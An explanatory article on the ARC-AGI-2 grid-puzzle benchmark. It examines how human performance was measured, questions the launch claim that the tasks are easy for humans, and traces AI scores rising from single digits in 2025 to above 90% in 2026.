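# ARC-AGI-2's 2025 launch claim: easy for humans, single digits for frontier AI

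## What is ARC-AGI-2, and what exactly was claimed at its launch?

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, made up of puzzles on coloured grids. The name is short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, and "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI with the breadth of human ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released it on 24 March 2025 as the successor to a test that Chollet had published in 2019. At the launch, the foundation announced that people had solved every evaluation puzzle, while the best AI systems scored in single digits. AI scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026, and researchers disagree about what the rise shows.

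### The puzzles

Each puzzle, called a "task", shows the solver a few example pairs, usually three, each with an input grid and an output grid. The same hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the output grid for a new test input. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours on a screen, while a program can receive the same grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9.

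ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a miniature task with grids of 2 by 2 cells. In the first example, one input cell has colour 1 and the other three are blank; in the output, all four cells have colour 1. The second and third examples follow the same pattern with colours 4 and 6. The test input has a single cell of colour 8, so the right answer is a grid full of 8s.

*Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, ARC Prize's public repository of the tasks, sets strict scoring rules. The solver chooses the height and width of the output grid and fills in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. If a task has more than one test input, the solver must get all of them right. People and machines both get two attempts at each test input, which researchers call "pass@2" scoring. (A line further down the same page still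 lists three attempts, apparently a leftover from the first version.) In the launch post, ARC Prize (2025) gave two reasons for allowing a second attempt: some tasks are ambiguous on purpose, so a solver needs a second guess to settle which reading is right, and it also reduces the effect of any ambiguity or mistake the designers overlooked.

Task e3721c99, from the published evaluation set, is closer to the real difficulty. Its input grid contains grey shapes, some with holes, and a few coloured rectangles that also have holes. The rectangles are a key. Ray, in *Building an ARC-2 Solver*, breaks the rule into steps: find each grey shape, count its holes, look up the colour for that number, and recolour the shape. If the rectangle with two holes were red, every grey shape with two holes would turn red.

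The rule is simple to state but harder to find, because the task comes with no instructions. The solver has to notice that the grey shapes take on the colours of the rectangles, and then work out that the number of holes links them, rather than size, outline or position. The AI systems that ARC Prize examined before the launch looked for symmetry, tried mirroring and other transformations, and identified the elements that connected parts of the grid, but they did not treat any of the pieces as standing for something else.

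### Why there is a second version

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, had the same format and aim. Chollet wanted a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without practice on that kind of problem. Every task therefore has its own rule, which a system cannot have memorised. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes notions such as objects, numbers and basic geometry. Language models grew 50,000-fold in the five years after its release, according to the benchmark's own page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, but made little progress on the test until late 2024.

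ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute-force search from early on. Together, the entries to a 2020 contest solved 49% of its private tasks, mostly by this method. A brute-force program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating, mirroring and recolouring, and keeps any combination that turns the example inputs into the example outputs. This takes computing time but very little of the adaptability that Chollet wanted to measure. Then in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers (a "reasoning model"), scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much computing it used. Those scores left little room to measure further progress.

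The evidence about people was also limited. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the 2025 contest, two people had tested the first version's private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. Their results show that the puzzles are solvable, but are little evidence of how the public would do.

For the new version the designers threw out of the evaluation sets every task that an entry had solved in the 2020 contest, and wrote new ones with four features meant to make them harder:

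- **Several rules at once.** A task may have a number of rules that interact, so that applying each one separately gives the wrong grid. The designers had found that AI systems coped well when a task had a single rule, or very few, for the whole grid.
- **Dependent steps.** The solver has to work out the result of one step before the next can begin, which makes it hard to jump straight to the answer.
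- **Rules that vary with context.** In task b5ca7ac4 the solver lifts shapes out and stacks them at one side of the grid. Whether they go left or right depends on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline.
- **Symbols defined inside the task.** The key of holes and colours in e3721c99 is an example. It means nothing outside that puzzle.

The designers arrived at this list partly by studying what the reasoning systems of the day got wrong, and no frontier system had solved any of the three tasks shown in the launch post. Early-2025 systems were bound to score low on a test built around their known failures. The failures were real, but "hard for AI" here meant hard for the generation of AI the designers had studied.

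### The data sets

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,360 tasks in all, as Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* counts them, in four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone | Teaching a system the format and the core knowledge |
| Public Evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-Private Evaluation | 120 | Commercial models, through their interfaces | The public leaderboard and the running contest scores |
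| Private Evaluation | 120 | No outside party | Final contest scores |

The training set mixes tasks from the first version with new ones, and ranges from very easy to very hard. The three evaluation sets are matched for difficulty, using results from people and AI systems, so that a system's scores on any two should differ by less than about one percentage point. If a system does far better on the published tasks than on the hidden ones, it has probably seen the published ones or its developers have tuned it to them.

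ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. This requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, after which ARC Prize cannot rule out a leak. Contest entries run on a machine without internet access, so the fully private set stays with the organisers.

### The wording of the claim

The announcement of 24 March 2025 contained several claims in a few sentences. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, credits the text to Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president.

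One claim compared the new version with the old one. ARC Prize described ARC-AGI-2 as even harder for AI "while maintaining the same relative ease for humans". In the same post's figures, people averaged 60% on the new puzzles, against 64.2% on the old ones, while the cheaper of two settings of the o3 preview fell from 75.7% to an estimated 4%. Saying that people did about as well as before and AI did far worse is a narrower claim than the heading of the next part of the post, "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".

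The foundation also claimed that at least two people had solved each task. Its post describes the number of attempts they needed in two ways. One is "in under 2 attempts", which literally means on the first try. The other is "2 attempts or less", which matches the rule for AI and must be what the foundation meant. In the post's table of data sets, the two-person standard applies only to the 360 evaluation tasks, and the 1,000 training tasks are labeled "uncalibrated".

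The launch post also said that "pure LLMs" (large language models that answer without a long chain of reasoning) scored 0%, and that public reasoning systems reached only single digits. The qualifier "public" mattered because the foundation guessed in the same post that o3 might reach 15% to 20% if someone spent thousands of dollars on each task.

A technical report by Chollet, Knoop, Kamradt, Bryan Landers and Henry Pinkard followed in May. In the accompanying post of 20 May, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize changed the standard for people to "two people in two attempts or less". It also made the claim about AI more exact, saying that no leading model had passed 5%, while comparable models routinely scored 20% to 50% on the first version. It now described the puzzles as "feasible for humans but still out of reach for AI", although it kept "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a design guideline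 later in the post. The foundation repeated both ideas in January 2026, writing in *ARC Prize 2025* that ARC tasks stay easy for humans and that its study had shown the new ones to be "solvable by humans with no prior training".

The two-person standard tests whether people can solve the puzzles at all, not whether they find them easy. If two people out of ten solve a puzzle, it is solvable, but most would hesitate to call it easy. Judging how easy the puzzles are requires knowing how many people failed and how long the puzzles took. Whether the puzzles are beyond AI is a separate question, which any new model could settle.

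### The first AI scores

These are the AI scores ARC Prize published at the launch for both versions of the test. The last column, cost per task, is the money spent on computing for each puzzle. The foundation said it would report this figure with every score from then on.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task (ARC-AGI-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview-low (OpenAI) | 75.7% | 4% (estimate) | $200 |
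| o1-pro (OpenAI) | about 50% | 1% (estimate) | $200 (estimate) |
| ARChitects (winner of the 2024 contest) | 53.5% | 3% | $0.25 |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 35% | 0.0% | $0.41 |
| R1 and R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 15.8% | 0.3% | $0.08 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 0.0% | $0.29 |

The highest score, 4% for OpenAI's o3 preview, is the least reliable. OpenAI had not released the model, and nobody had run it on the whole new test. The foundation estimated the score from the model's results on old tasks that carried over into the new version. The 1% for o1-pro was also an estimate from partial results. Among the systems with a complete score, the ARChitects' contest program did best at 3%, while o3-mini-high, a commercial reasoning model, solved no tasks.

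The 0% reported for language models without reasoning was also slightly off. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3% among the early results. On a set of 120 tasks, each task is worth about 0.8 of a percentage point, so 1.3% is one or two tasks.

OpenAI released o3 in April, and ARC Prize could then test it directly. It scored 2.9% at its medium setting, and the smaller o4-mini scored 2.3%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The leaderboard soon listed both scores a tenth of a point higher. At the high setting, both models timed out or gave no answer on most tasks, so the most expensive versions had no usable score.

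The technical report gives a second set of starting scores, dated 14 May 2025. o3 (medium) and o3-mini (high) tied for the highest score at 3.0%, followed by the ARChitects' program at 2.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 at 0.9%. The report warns that scores below 5% are mostly noise. For example, o3-mini (high) scored 0.0% in March and 3.0% seven weeks later, a difference of three or four puzzles.

If the warning is right, it weakens part of the launch claim. Every AI score in both sets is under 5%, so the scores would not support ranking the systems or contrasting language models at zero with reasoning systems in single digits. The large gap is between the two versions of the test. Systems that scored between 10% and 76% on the old puzzles all scored close to zero on the new ones.

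## How was human performance measured, and does it show that the tasks are easy?

ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the puzzles in person and kept only the ones that at least two people solved. The results are good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the puzzles are easy, because participants on average failed between a third and a half of the evaluation tasks.

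### The study

The technical report describes three rounds of testing between November 2024 and May 2025, most of it in San Diego. Some of the 407 participants came more than once, for a total of 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. Participants filled in a short survey, completed a tutorial on the interface and then worked through puzzles on a computer in a conference room. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $150 for attending, plus $5 for each task they solved.

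The report counts results by "test pair", which means one test input and its correct output. Most tasks in the study had one test pair, and about a third had more. ARC Prize tested 1,417 candidate tasks, which contained 1,848 test pairs. An attempt is one person's go at one test pair, including a second answer if the first was wrong. Participants made 13,405 attempts, about 33 each, and 62% were successful. The median attempt took 2.3 minutes.

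ARC Prize found no clear relationship between people's survey answers and their results, and reasonably took this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving and not specialist knowledge. However, the report gives little detail about recruitment, except that participants came from varied professions and had varied experience of programming, mathematics and puzzles. People who volunteer for a 90-minute test session are not a random sample of the public.

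### What the 100% means

ARC Prize dropped any candidate task that didn't meet the two-person standard as too hard. The 100% "human panel" score on its leaderboard is therefore partly a result of selection, since the evaluation sets excluded puzzles that almost nobody could solve.

The share of candidate tasks that passed is more informative. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that more than 300 tasks had fewer than two solvers, based on a chart in the technical report. That is over a fifth of the 1,417 tasks that ARC Prize tested.

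People did better on the first version of the test, even with no tasks filtered out. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 online workers on its 800 public tasks, with about ten people trying each task. Over 90% of the tasks had at least three solvers, although participants had three attempts rather than the two ARC-AGI-2 allows. Even allowing for the extra attempt, the candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 were probably harder for people than the old tasks.

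A two-person filter also depends on luck. Suppose that only one person in nine can solve a certain task, and that nine people try it. The chance that nobody solves it is (8/9)^9, or about 35%. The chance that exactly one person does is 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)^8, which simplifies to (8/9)^8, or about 39%. The chance that at least two people solve it is what remains:

1 − (8/9)^9 − (8/9)^8 ≈ 26%

So a task that only one person in nine can solve would still pass the filter about a quarter of the time. About 14% of the time, the filter would also reject a task that one person in three can solve. The number of very hard tasks in the evaluation sets depends on how many the designers wrote.

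The results can also depend on who takes the test. *ARCANA* (2026), a separate benchmark of analogy puzzles, used the same two-person measure but kept the tasks that failed it. Of its 200 tasks, 96% were solved by at least two people, but average accuracy was only 69%. One of the failed tasks relied on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of six participants knew. ARC tasks don't need that kind of knowledge, but the gap shows how much higher a two-person score can be than average accuracy.

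For tasks with several test inputs, the filter was also looser than ARC Prize's all-or-nothing scoring rule. A person counted as having solved a task if they got at least one of its test pairs right within two attempts, so a task with two test inputs could pass even if nobody solved both. The difference is probably small in practice, since someone who has found the rule for one grid can usually apply it to another. But for these tasks, the filter does not establish that two people met the standard set for AI.

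ARC Prize has since used the same filter as a test of ease. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on an interactive successor made up of small games, describes two full solutions as the minimum "easy for humans" threshold. This bar is so low that one game passed even though 12 of 14 players failed to finish it, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In the same results, players completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games, which the designers made easier than the hidden ones.

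### Four different averages

ARC Prize has published at least four figures for how well individual people did on ARC-AGI-2. They differ mainly because they cover different tasks.

| Average | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | The Semi-Private Evaluation set, according to the notes under the table | Launch post |
| 62% | All attempts, including those on tasks that ARC Prize later dropped | Technical report |
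| 66% | The 120 Public Evaluation tasks | Task repository |
| 75% | Test pairs that passed the filter, including those in the training set | Technical report |

The rise from 62% to 75% comes largely from removing the hardest candidates. The 75% figure also includes many training tasks, which are easier on average, so it is a poor guide to how hard people find the leaderboard puzzles. The 60% and 66% figures are more relevant, but they should be closer together if the evaluation sets are as well matched as ARC Prize says. One possible reason for the gap is that testing continued until May 2025, after the launch post came out in March.

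The LessWrong critique arrives at a lower number. Using the chart in the technical report, it estimates that an average of 4.8 people solved each Semi-Private task (corrected from 4.3). ARC Prize had said that about 9 to 10 participants attempted each task. Dividing 4.8 by 9 or 10 gives 53% or 48%, so the typical participant would have solved only about half of the tasks.

This estimate is probably too low, because the figure of 9 to 10 people looks like a mistake. It matches the 9.5 you get by dividing the 13,405 attempts by the 1,417 tasks. But participants made those attempts on test pairs, so anyone who tried both pairs of a two-pair task counts twice. Dividing by the 1,848 test pairs gives 7.3 people per pair. *ARC Prize 2025* also states that between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, so an average of 9 to 10 would require nearly every task to have reached the maximum.

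If about 7.3 people saw each Semi-Private task, 4.8 solvers per task would be 66%, the same as the average in the task repository. The match could be a coincidence. The true figure under the official rule may also be somewhat lower, because the count of solvers includes people who solved only part of a task. ARC Prize has released its human testing data on Hugging Face, so a direct count could establish the figure.

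Averages also hide large differences between people. On ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks, LeGris and colleagues found that 34% of participants solved every task they tried, usually five, while 17% solved none. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found a similar spread on 75 ARC problems with three attempts each. The average score was 80%, but individual scores ranged from 14% to 100%.

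### Comparing the two versions

The launch table lists a human panel score of 98% for the first version and 100% for the second, which makes the new puzzles look slightly easier for people. The LessWrong critique points out that the two scores are different measures. The 98% was the higher of the two early testers' individual scores, and their pooled score would also be 100%.

No comparable individual score exists for ARC-AGI-2. The critic knew of nobody who had solved all 120 Semi-Private tasks, and the study was not designed to find such a person, since participants attempted only 33 test pairs on average.

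The launch table also compares averages based on different numbers of attempts. The 64.2% for the old puzzles comes from LeGris and colleagues, who gave people three attempts, while the new study gave two. After two attempts, their participants averaged 60.2% on the old puzzles, almost the same as the new study's 60% on the new ones. This supports ARC Prize's claim of "the same relative ease" better than its own table does.

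But the conditions were very different. LeGris and colleagues paid online workers $10 for five tasks, with a possible $1 bonus, and scored only the first test input of each task. They also kept the tasks that nobody could solve. ARC Prize paid far more, tested people in person and removed the hardest puzzles before choosing its evaluation sets. About a quarter of the online workers who received evaluation tasks left before finishing, which adds to the uncertainty. LeGris and colleagues put the plausible range for two attempts at 52% to 65%. I would expect the results from two samples this different to match only if some of these differences cancelled out.

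### Time, pay and cost

ARC Prize has published conflicting figures for how long people take. The technical report gives a median of 2.3 minutes per attempt and an average of 2.7 minutes for completed tasks. A year later, *ARC-AGI-3* put the average at about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. If those later figures are right, the new puzzles take people ten times as long as the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with "the same relative ease".

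The 30-second figure is also doubtful. LeGris and colleagues' participants spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the first version's evaluation tasks. Those who succeeded spent an average of 1 minute 37 seconds just on pauses in which they seemed to be thinking.

The way ARC Prize paid people probably explains why they spent less time on puzzles meant to be harder. According to a later revision of the LessWrong critique, paying $5 per solved task within a fixed 90 minutes rewards people for skipping hard puzzles and looking for easier ones. The online workers in the earlier study had a set number of tasks and no time limit on any of them, so they had no such reason to hurry.

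The successor study, which used the same session length and the same $5 bonus, provides some direct evidence for this. A small number of its participants rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones, and ARC Prize excluded their sessions from its analysis. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, the median time was 2.2 minutes for successful attempts and 2.3 minutes for all attempts. If most people had kept working on the puzzles they found difficult, the failed attempts should have raised the overall median more.

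Skipping would have lowered the human scores, so the averages may understate what people can do with more time. The short times are also weak evidence that the tasks are easy, because they include people who gave up early.

The launch table gives a human cost of $17 per task, which ARC Prize based on the attendance fee and the $5 bonus. This fits the cost of one person solving one task, since someone who solved 11 tasks in a session would have earned about $12 per task from the attendance fee, plus the $5. ARC Prize said it set its payments to encourage attendance, and that the true limit was probably $2 to $5 per task. Only 70% of those who registered attended.

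However, the table lists the same $17 beside the panel's 100%, even though that score required several people per task. At the stated rates, participant payments for the whole study would have totaled roughly $90,000 to $120,000, or about $65 to $85 per task tested. In a comparison with AI, the $17 corresponds to the average human score.

### The case for the panel score

ARC Prize can defend the 100% figure without relying on the average. Untrained people solved every evaluation task on first sight, under the same two-attempt rule as AI systems, though this is uncertain for tasks with several test inputs.

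LeGris and colleagues distinguish average performance, which depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part, from competence, which is whether any person can solve the problem at all. They consider competence the more durable measure. If the aim is to find problems that humans can solve but AI can't, a puzzle that two ordinary people have solved qualifies, even if five others failed.

The average human score also supports the launch claim, at least in relative terms. Even if the LessWrong estimate of about 50% is right, people scored at least ten times as high as the AI systems of May 2025, none of which had passed 5%.

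The panel score is a poor benchmark for a single AI system, though. It pools the successes of about 400 people and leaves out their failures, while an AI system has to answer every task itself. A fair test would either pool the answers of many AI systems in the same way or compare one system with the average person. A system would pass the average person at between 50% and 66%, well below the 100% on the leaderboard.

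### Do some puzzles have more than one right answer?

People may also have failed some tasks because the puzzles were ambiguous. The LessWrong critique raises this possibility, although its author thought the tasks were more likely just tricky. If a puzzle has two or three equally valid answers, even a perfect solver has to guess which one the designers intended. The author suggested that such a solver might average only 50% or 33% on these tasks, and that if they were common enough, AI scores would stall at around the human average.

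Some ARC tasks are ambiguous, and some of that ambiguity is deliberate. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), which presents a program that treats the puzzles as images, describes a task in which blue lines extend across the grid and some red boxes turn blue. The rule could be that a box changes only if a line goes through it, or that touching it is enough. The program submitted one answer for each reading. The same paper describes most ARC tasks as unambiguous.

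A solver who sees both readings and has two attempts is sure to get such a task right. If there are three equally good readings, the chance is two in three. The estimates of 50% and 33% would apply to a solver with only one attempt.

Later AI results make widespread ambiguity unlikely. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's winning contest entry scored 91.25% on the Private Evaluation set. Suppose that every ambiguous task had three equally good answers and that Chen's program made no other mistakes. It would then fail a third of the ambiguous tasks on average, so the 8.75 points it missed would mean that about 26% of the set was ambiguous. The real share is probably much smaller, because the program is unlikely to have solved every other task.

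The weakness in this reasoning is that a program trained on many ARC puzzles may have learned which kinds of rule the designers prefer, and could then pick the intended answer more often than chance. People seeing the puzzles for the first time would not have that advantage, so ambiguity could have lowered their scores more than the program's.

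## How fast did AI scores rise, and by what means?

The best AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from about 3% in May 2025 to 54% in December 2025 and 90.4% in July 2026. The gains came from stronger reasoning models and from software that made those models check and revise their work. Small programs in a separate offline contest lagged behind until December 2026, when the contest announced a winner that had scored 91.25%.

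### Scores on the Semi-Private set

Scores on the Semi-Private Evaluation set are the most reliable because ARC Prize runs and verifies them. The first two scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which covers systems by independent developers. The 2025 scores for Gemini, Claude and Poetiq are from ARC Prize's (2025) review of that year's contest. Johan Land describes his solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, which also gives the GPT-5.2 Pro score. The last two rows are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

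| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Eric Pang's program search | 26.0% | about $4 |
| 16 September 2025 | Jeremy Berman's instruction search | 29.4% | about $30 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software running Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| Winter 2025–26 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 54.2% | – |
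| Winter 2025–26 | Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, high setting | 88.3% | – |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum setting | 90.4% | – |

The leaderboard lists costs of $476 for Pang and $3,648 for Berman. These look like totals for all 120 tasks, so the table shows each figure divided by 120.

The date AI passed the average person depends on which human average is used. Poetiq's 54%, the first verified score above 50% according to IntuitionLabs, was higher than the LessWrong estimate of about half. Land's 72.9% also beat the 60% and 66% that ARC Prize had reported for people on the evaluation tasks. AI therefore overtook the average participant within about a year of the launch, although Land's solver cost more than twice the $17 per task that ARC Prize had listed for people.

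Claude Opus 5 had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 by 24 July 2026. Another model may well have done so earlier, since ARC Prize called the result "competitive with previous frontier leaders" and did not claim a record for this version of the test. ARC Prize also said the result cost slightly more than theirs.

Scores on the published tasks are weaker evidence, and developers usually report their own. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* covers one of the four scores below, Case and Danger report another in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, and the other two are on the community leaderboard.

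| Date | System | Score on published tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 7.8% | about $2 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq's software running GPT-5.2 | 75% | under $8 |
| April 2026 | Noemon's solver running Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | $4 |
| 2026 | AlexNot, a program with no neural network | 13.33% | $0.000035 |

The leaderboard labels the Tiny Recursive Model and Noemon scores "Public Train". If the label is accurate, these scores cover the easier training tasks, and Noemon's 92.5% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 90.4%.

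### The open-source contest

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entries run offline, so they can't call commercial models. Developers must publish their code to win a prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), a contest team's paper that is separate from ARC Prize's own report of May 2025, describes a limit of 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 tasks, or three minutes per task.

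NVARC, a team of two NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the Private Evaluation set, at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, and the fourth- and fifth-place teams scored under 7%. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at 37.6%, but it cost eleven times as much per task as NVARC.

A year later the gap had closed. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Chen scored about one task higher than Claude Opus 5. The two were tested on different task sets matched in difficulty, and Chen's set is better protected against leaks.

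On the 2025 contest page, *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation offered a $700,000 Grand Prize to teams that reached 85%, and none did. For 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the foundation would award a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best written account of a solution, judged on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for a score of 85%. Under an earlier draft of the ARC Prize page, the Grand Prize would have gone to the top score.

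Faisal says a score of 85% unlocks the Grand Prize, which doesn't match the final terms. He also says the four teams shared the bonus. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the Grand Prize.

### Longer chains of reasoning

A reasoning model can propose a rule, test it on the example pairs and replace it if it fails, all before giving an answer. ARC Prize found such self-correction in the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5. In one passage, the model wrote that "the current solution might not fully satisfy the puzzle's constraints" and then re-examined the layout.

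Companies sell settings that allow more or less of this reasoning, which they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). On one task from the first version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for longer, used 138,000, about 1,400 times as many. Since 96 tokens were enough for that task, much of the extra reasoning was unnecessary. On harder puzzles, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to catch a mistake.

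By mid-2026, extra reasoning added little to scores. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning setting from high to maximum increased its ARC-AGI-2 score by 2.1 percentage points, or two to three tasks. It made no difference on ARC-AGI-1, where the model scored 97.5% at both settings. Most of the improvement since 2025 must therefore come from the models themselves, including how well they use the reasoning they are allowed.

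### Refinement loops

A refinement loop moves some of the checking out of the model and into ordinary software. Poetiq's is the best-known example. Going by The Decoder's description, it works roughly like this:

1. The model studies the example pairs and writes a short program meant to turn each input grid into its output grid.
2. The software runs the program and checks the results.
3. If there are errors, the system revises the program and tries again.
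4. The software repeats the whole process in several independent runs and combines their answers.

This suits ARC puzzles unusually well because every task comes with a few solved examples. The software can use them to reject wrong rules without knowing the solution to the test input. But it can't guarantee that a rule is right, since one may fit every example and still fail on the test input.

Poetiq's loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without changing the model, but the cost per task rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task. With GPT-5.2, it reported 75% on the public tasks for under $8, so a newer model seems to have made the loop both more accurate and cheaper.

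GPT-5.2 Pro also reached 54.2% without Poetiq's software. This fits a prediction in *ARC Prize 2025* that AI companies would eventually build general versions of these loops into their own products.

Two independent developers had used refinement loops earlier in 2025. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman explains that he had previously used a model to write and improve Python programs, but switched to plain English because ARC-AGI-2's rules were often too complicated to express neatly in code. One model writes instructions for solving the puzzle, and another follows them on the example inputs. The system scores the instructions by how well the resulting grids match the correct ones, then develops new instructions from the best. The drawback is that a model can misread an instruction, whereas a program gives the same output every time.

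Pang kept to Python and had his system build a library of useful functions as it went. It scored 3.4 points lower than Berman's at about an eighth of the cost.

Land concentrated on choosing between answers. His solver generates candidates by reasoning in text, working from images and writing code. A judge model then compares the reasoning behind all of them in a single prompt. Land argues that models often produce fluent, consistent reasoning that is confidently wrong, so having a correct answer among the candidates is of little use if the system can't identify it.

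### Test-time training and synthetic puzzles

Contest entries had to use much smaller models. NVARC used one with 4 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers adjusted during training. These normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the program adjusts them again for each new puzzle, using the puzzle's own example pairs, before answering the test input. Three examples are very few to learn from, so developers typically add altered copies, such as rotated or recoloured grids.

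The model also needs a good starting point, and 1,000 training tasks are too few to provide one. NVARC relied heavily on synthetic puzzles, which a computer can generate in large numbers. The 2026 *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes how its contest team generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks to train a model with about 200 million parameters. The team made them partly by exploiting symmetry and partly with cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to simple rules.

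NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024, which also used test-time training and scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the launch. Most of the rise to 24% therefore came from developing a known technique, and better synthetic data played a large part. NVIDIA presented the result as a small model outperforming far larger ones. That was true of the models available at the launch, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored higher by the end of the year.

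The jump from 24% to 91% is harder to explain. Faisal attributes progress in the 2026 contests to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which is too general to show what Chen did differently. Symbolic reasoning here means working with explicit rules or programs. AlexNot gives a modest example of what it can add. Case and Danger's program searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, without any neural network, and takes 30 seconds of processor time per task. It solved 16 of the 120 public tasks. Combined with NVARC's program, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so the two methods probably solve partly different puzzles. Their combined score is still almost 60 points below Chen's. The winning code is open source, so other researchers can test which parts matter.

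### Very small networks

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, won the 2025 contest's top paper award. It scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 45% on ARC-AGI-1. NVARC's main model was more than 500 times larger and scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2.

The network gets so much out of so few parameters by running repeatedly on the same puzzle. It keeps a current answer, *y*, and a set of working notes in the form of numbers, *z*. Given the puzzle *x*, each round has two parts:

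z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The network *f* first updates its notes several times using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes. It then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can do this for up to 16 rounds, so it has chances to correct an early mistake.

The 8% needs some caution because it appears on the leaderboard as a self-reported score on published tasks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the 27-million-parameter system that Jolicoeur-Martineau built on, scored 2.0% when ARC Prize tested it on the Semi-Private set.

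CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It has no earlier training and starts from random values for every puzzle. It looks for the most compact description of the puzzle, on the theory that the shortest description will capture the rule. It scored 4% on ARC-AGI-2, within the range that ARC Prize called mostly noise in its May 2025 report, but at least 20% on ARC-AGI-1.

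Small networks improved quickly after that. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. The model exceeded NVARC's winning 2025 score with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

### How the forecasts turned out

At launch, ARC Prize guessed that o3 would score 15% to 20% at a cost of thousands of dollars per task. This guess was never properly tested, because the released model produced no usable score at its high setting. But eight months after the launch, NVARC scored above 20% for only $0.20 per task.

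The launch post also stated that "log-linear scaling is insufficient". Under log-linear scaling, each tenfold increase in spending raises a score by the same number of points, so high scores quickly become unaffordable. As a rough illustration, Poetiq's loop gained 23 points for about 38 times the cost, or 14.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, getting from 54% to 85% would have cost about $4,200 per task.

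Nobody had to pay that. Chen passed 85% on a budget of about 42 cents per task, so the forecast holds up if it means that spending more on the same system wouldn't be enough. If "scaling" also covers training larger models on more data, the forecast is too vague to judge, because the published scores don't separate the effect of model size from that of better methods.

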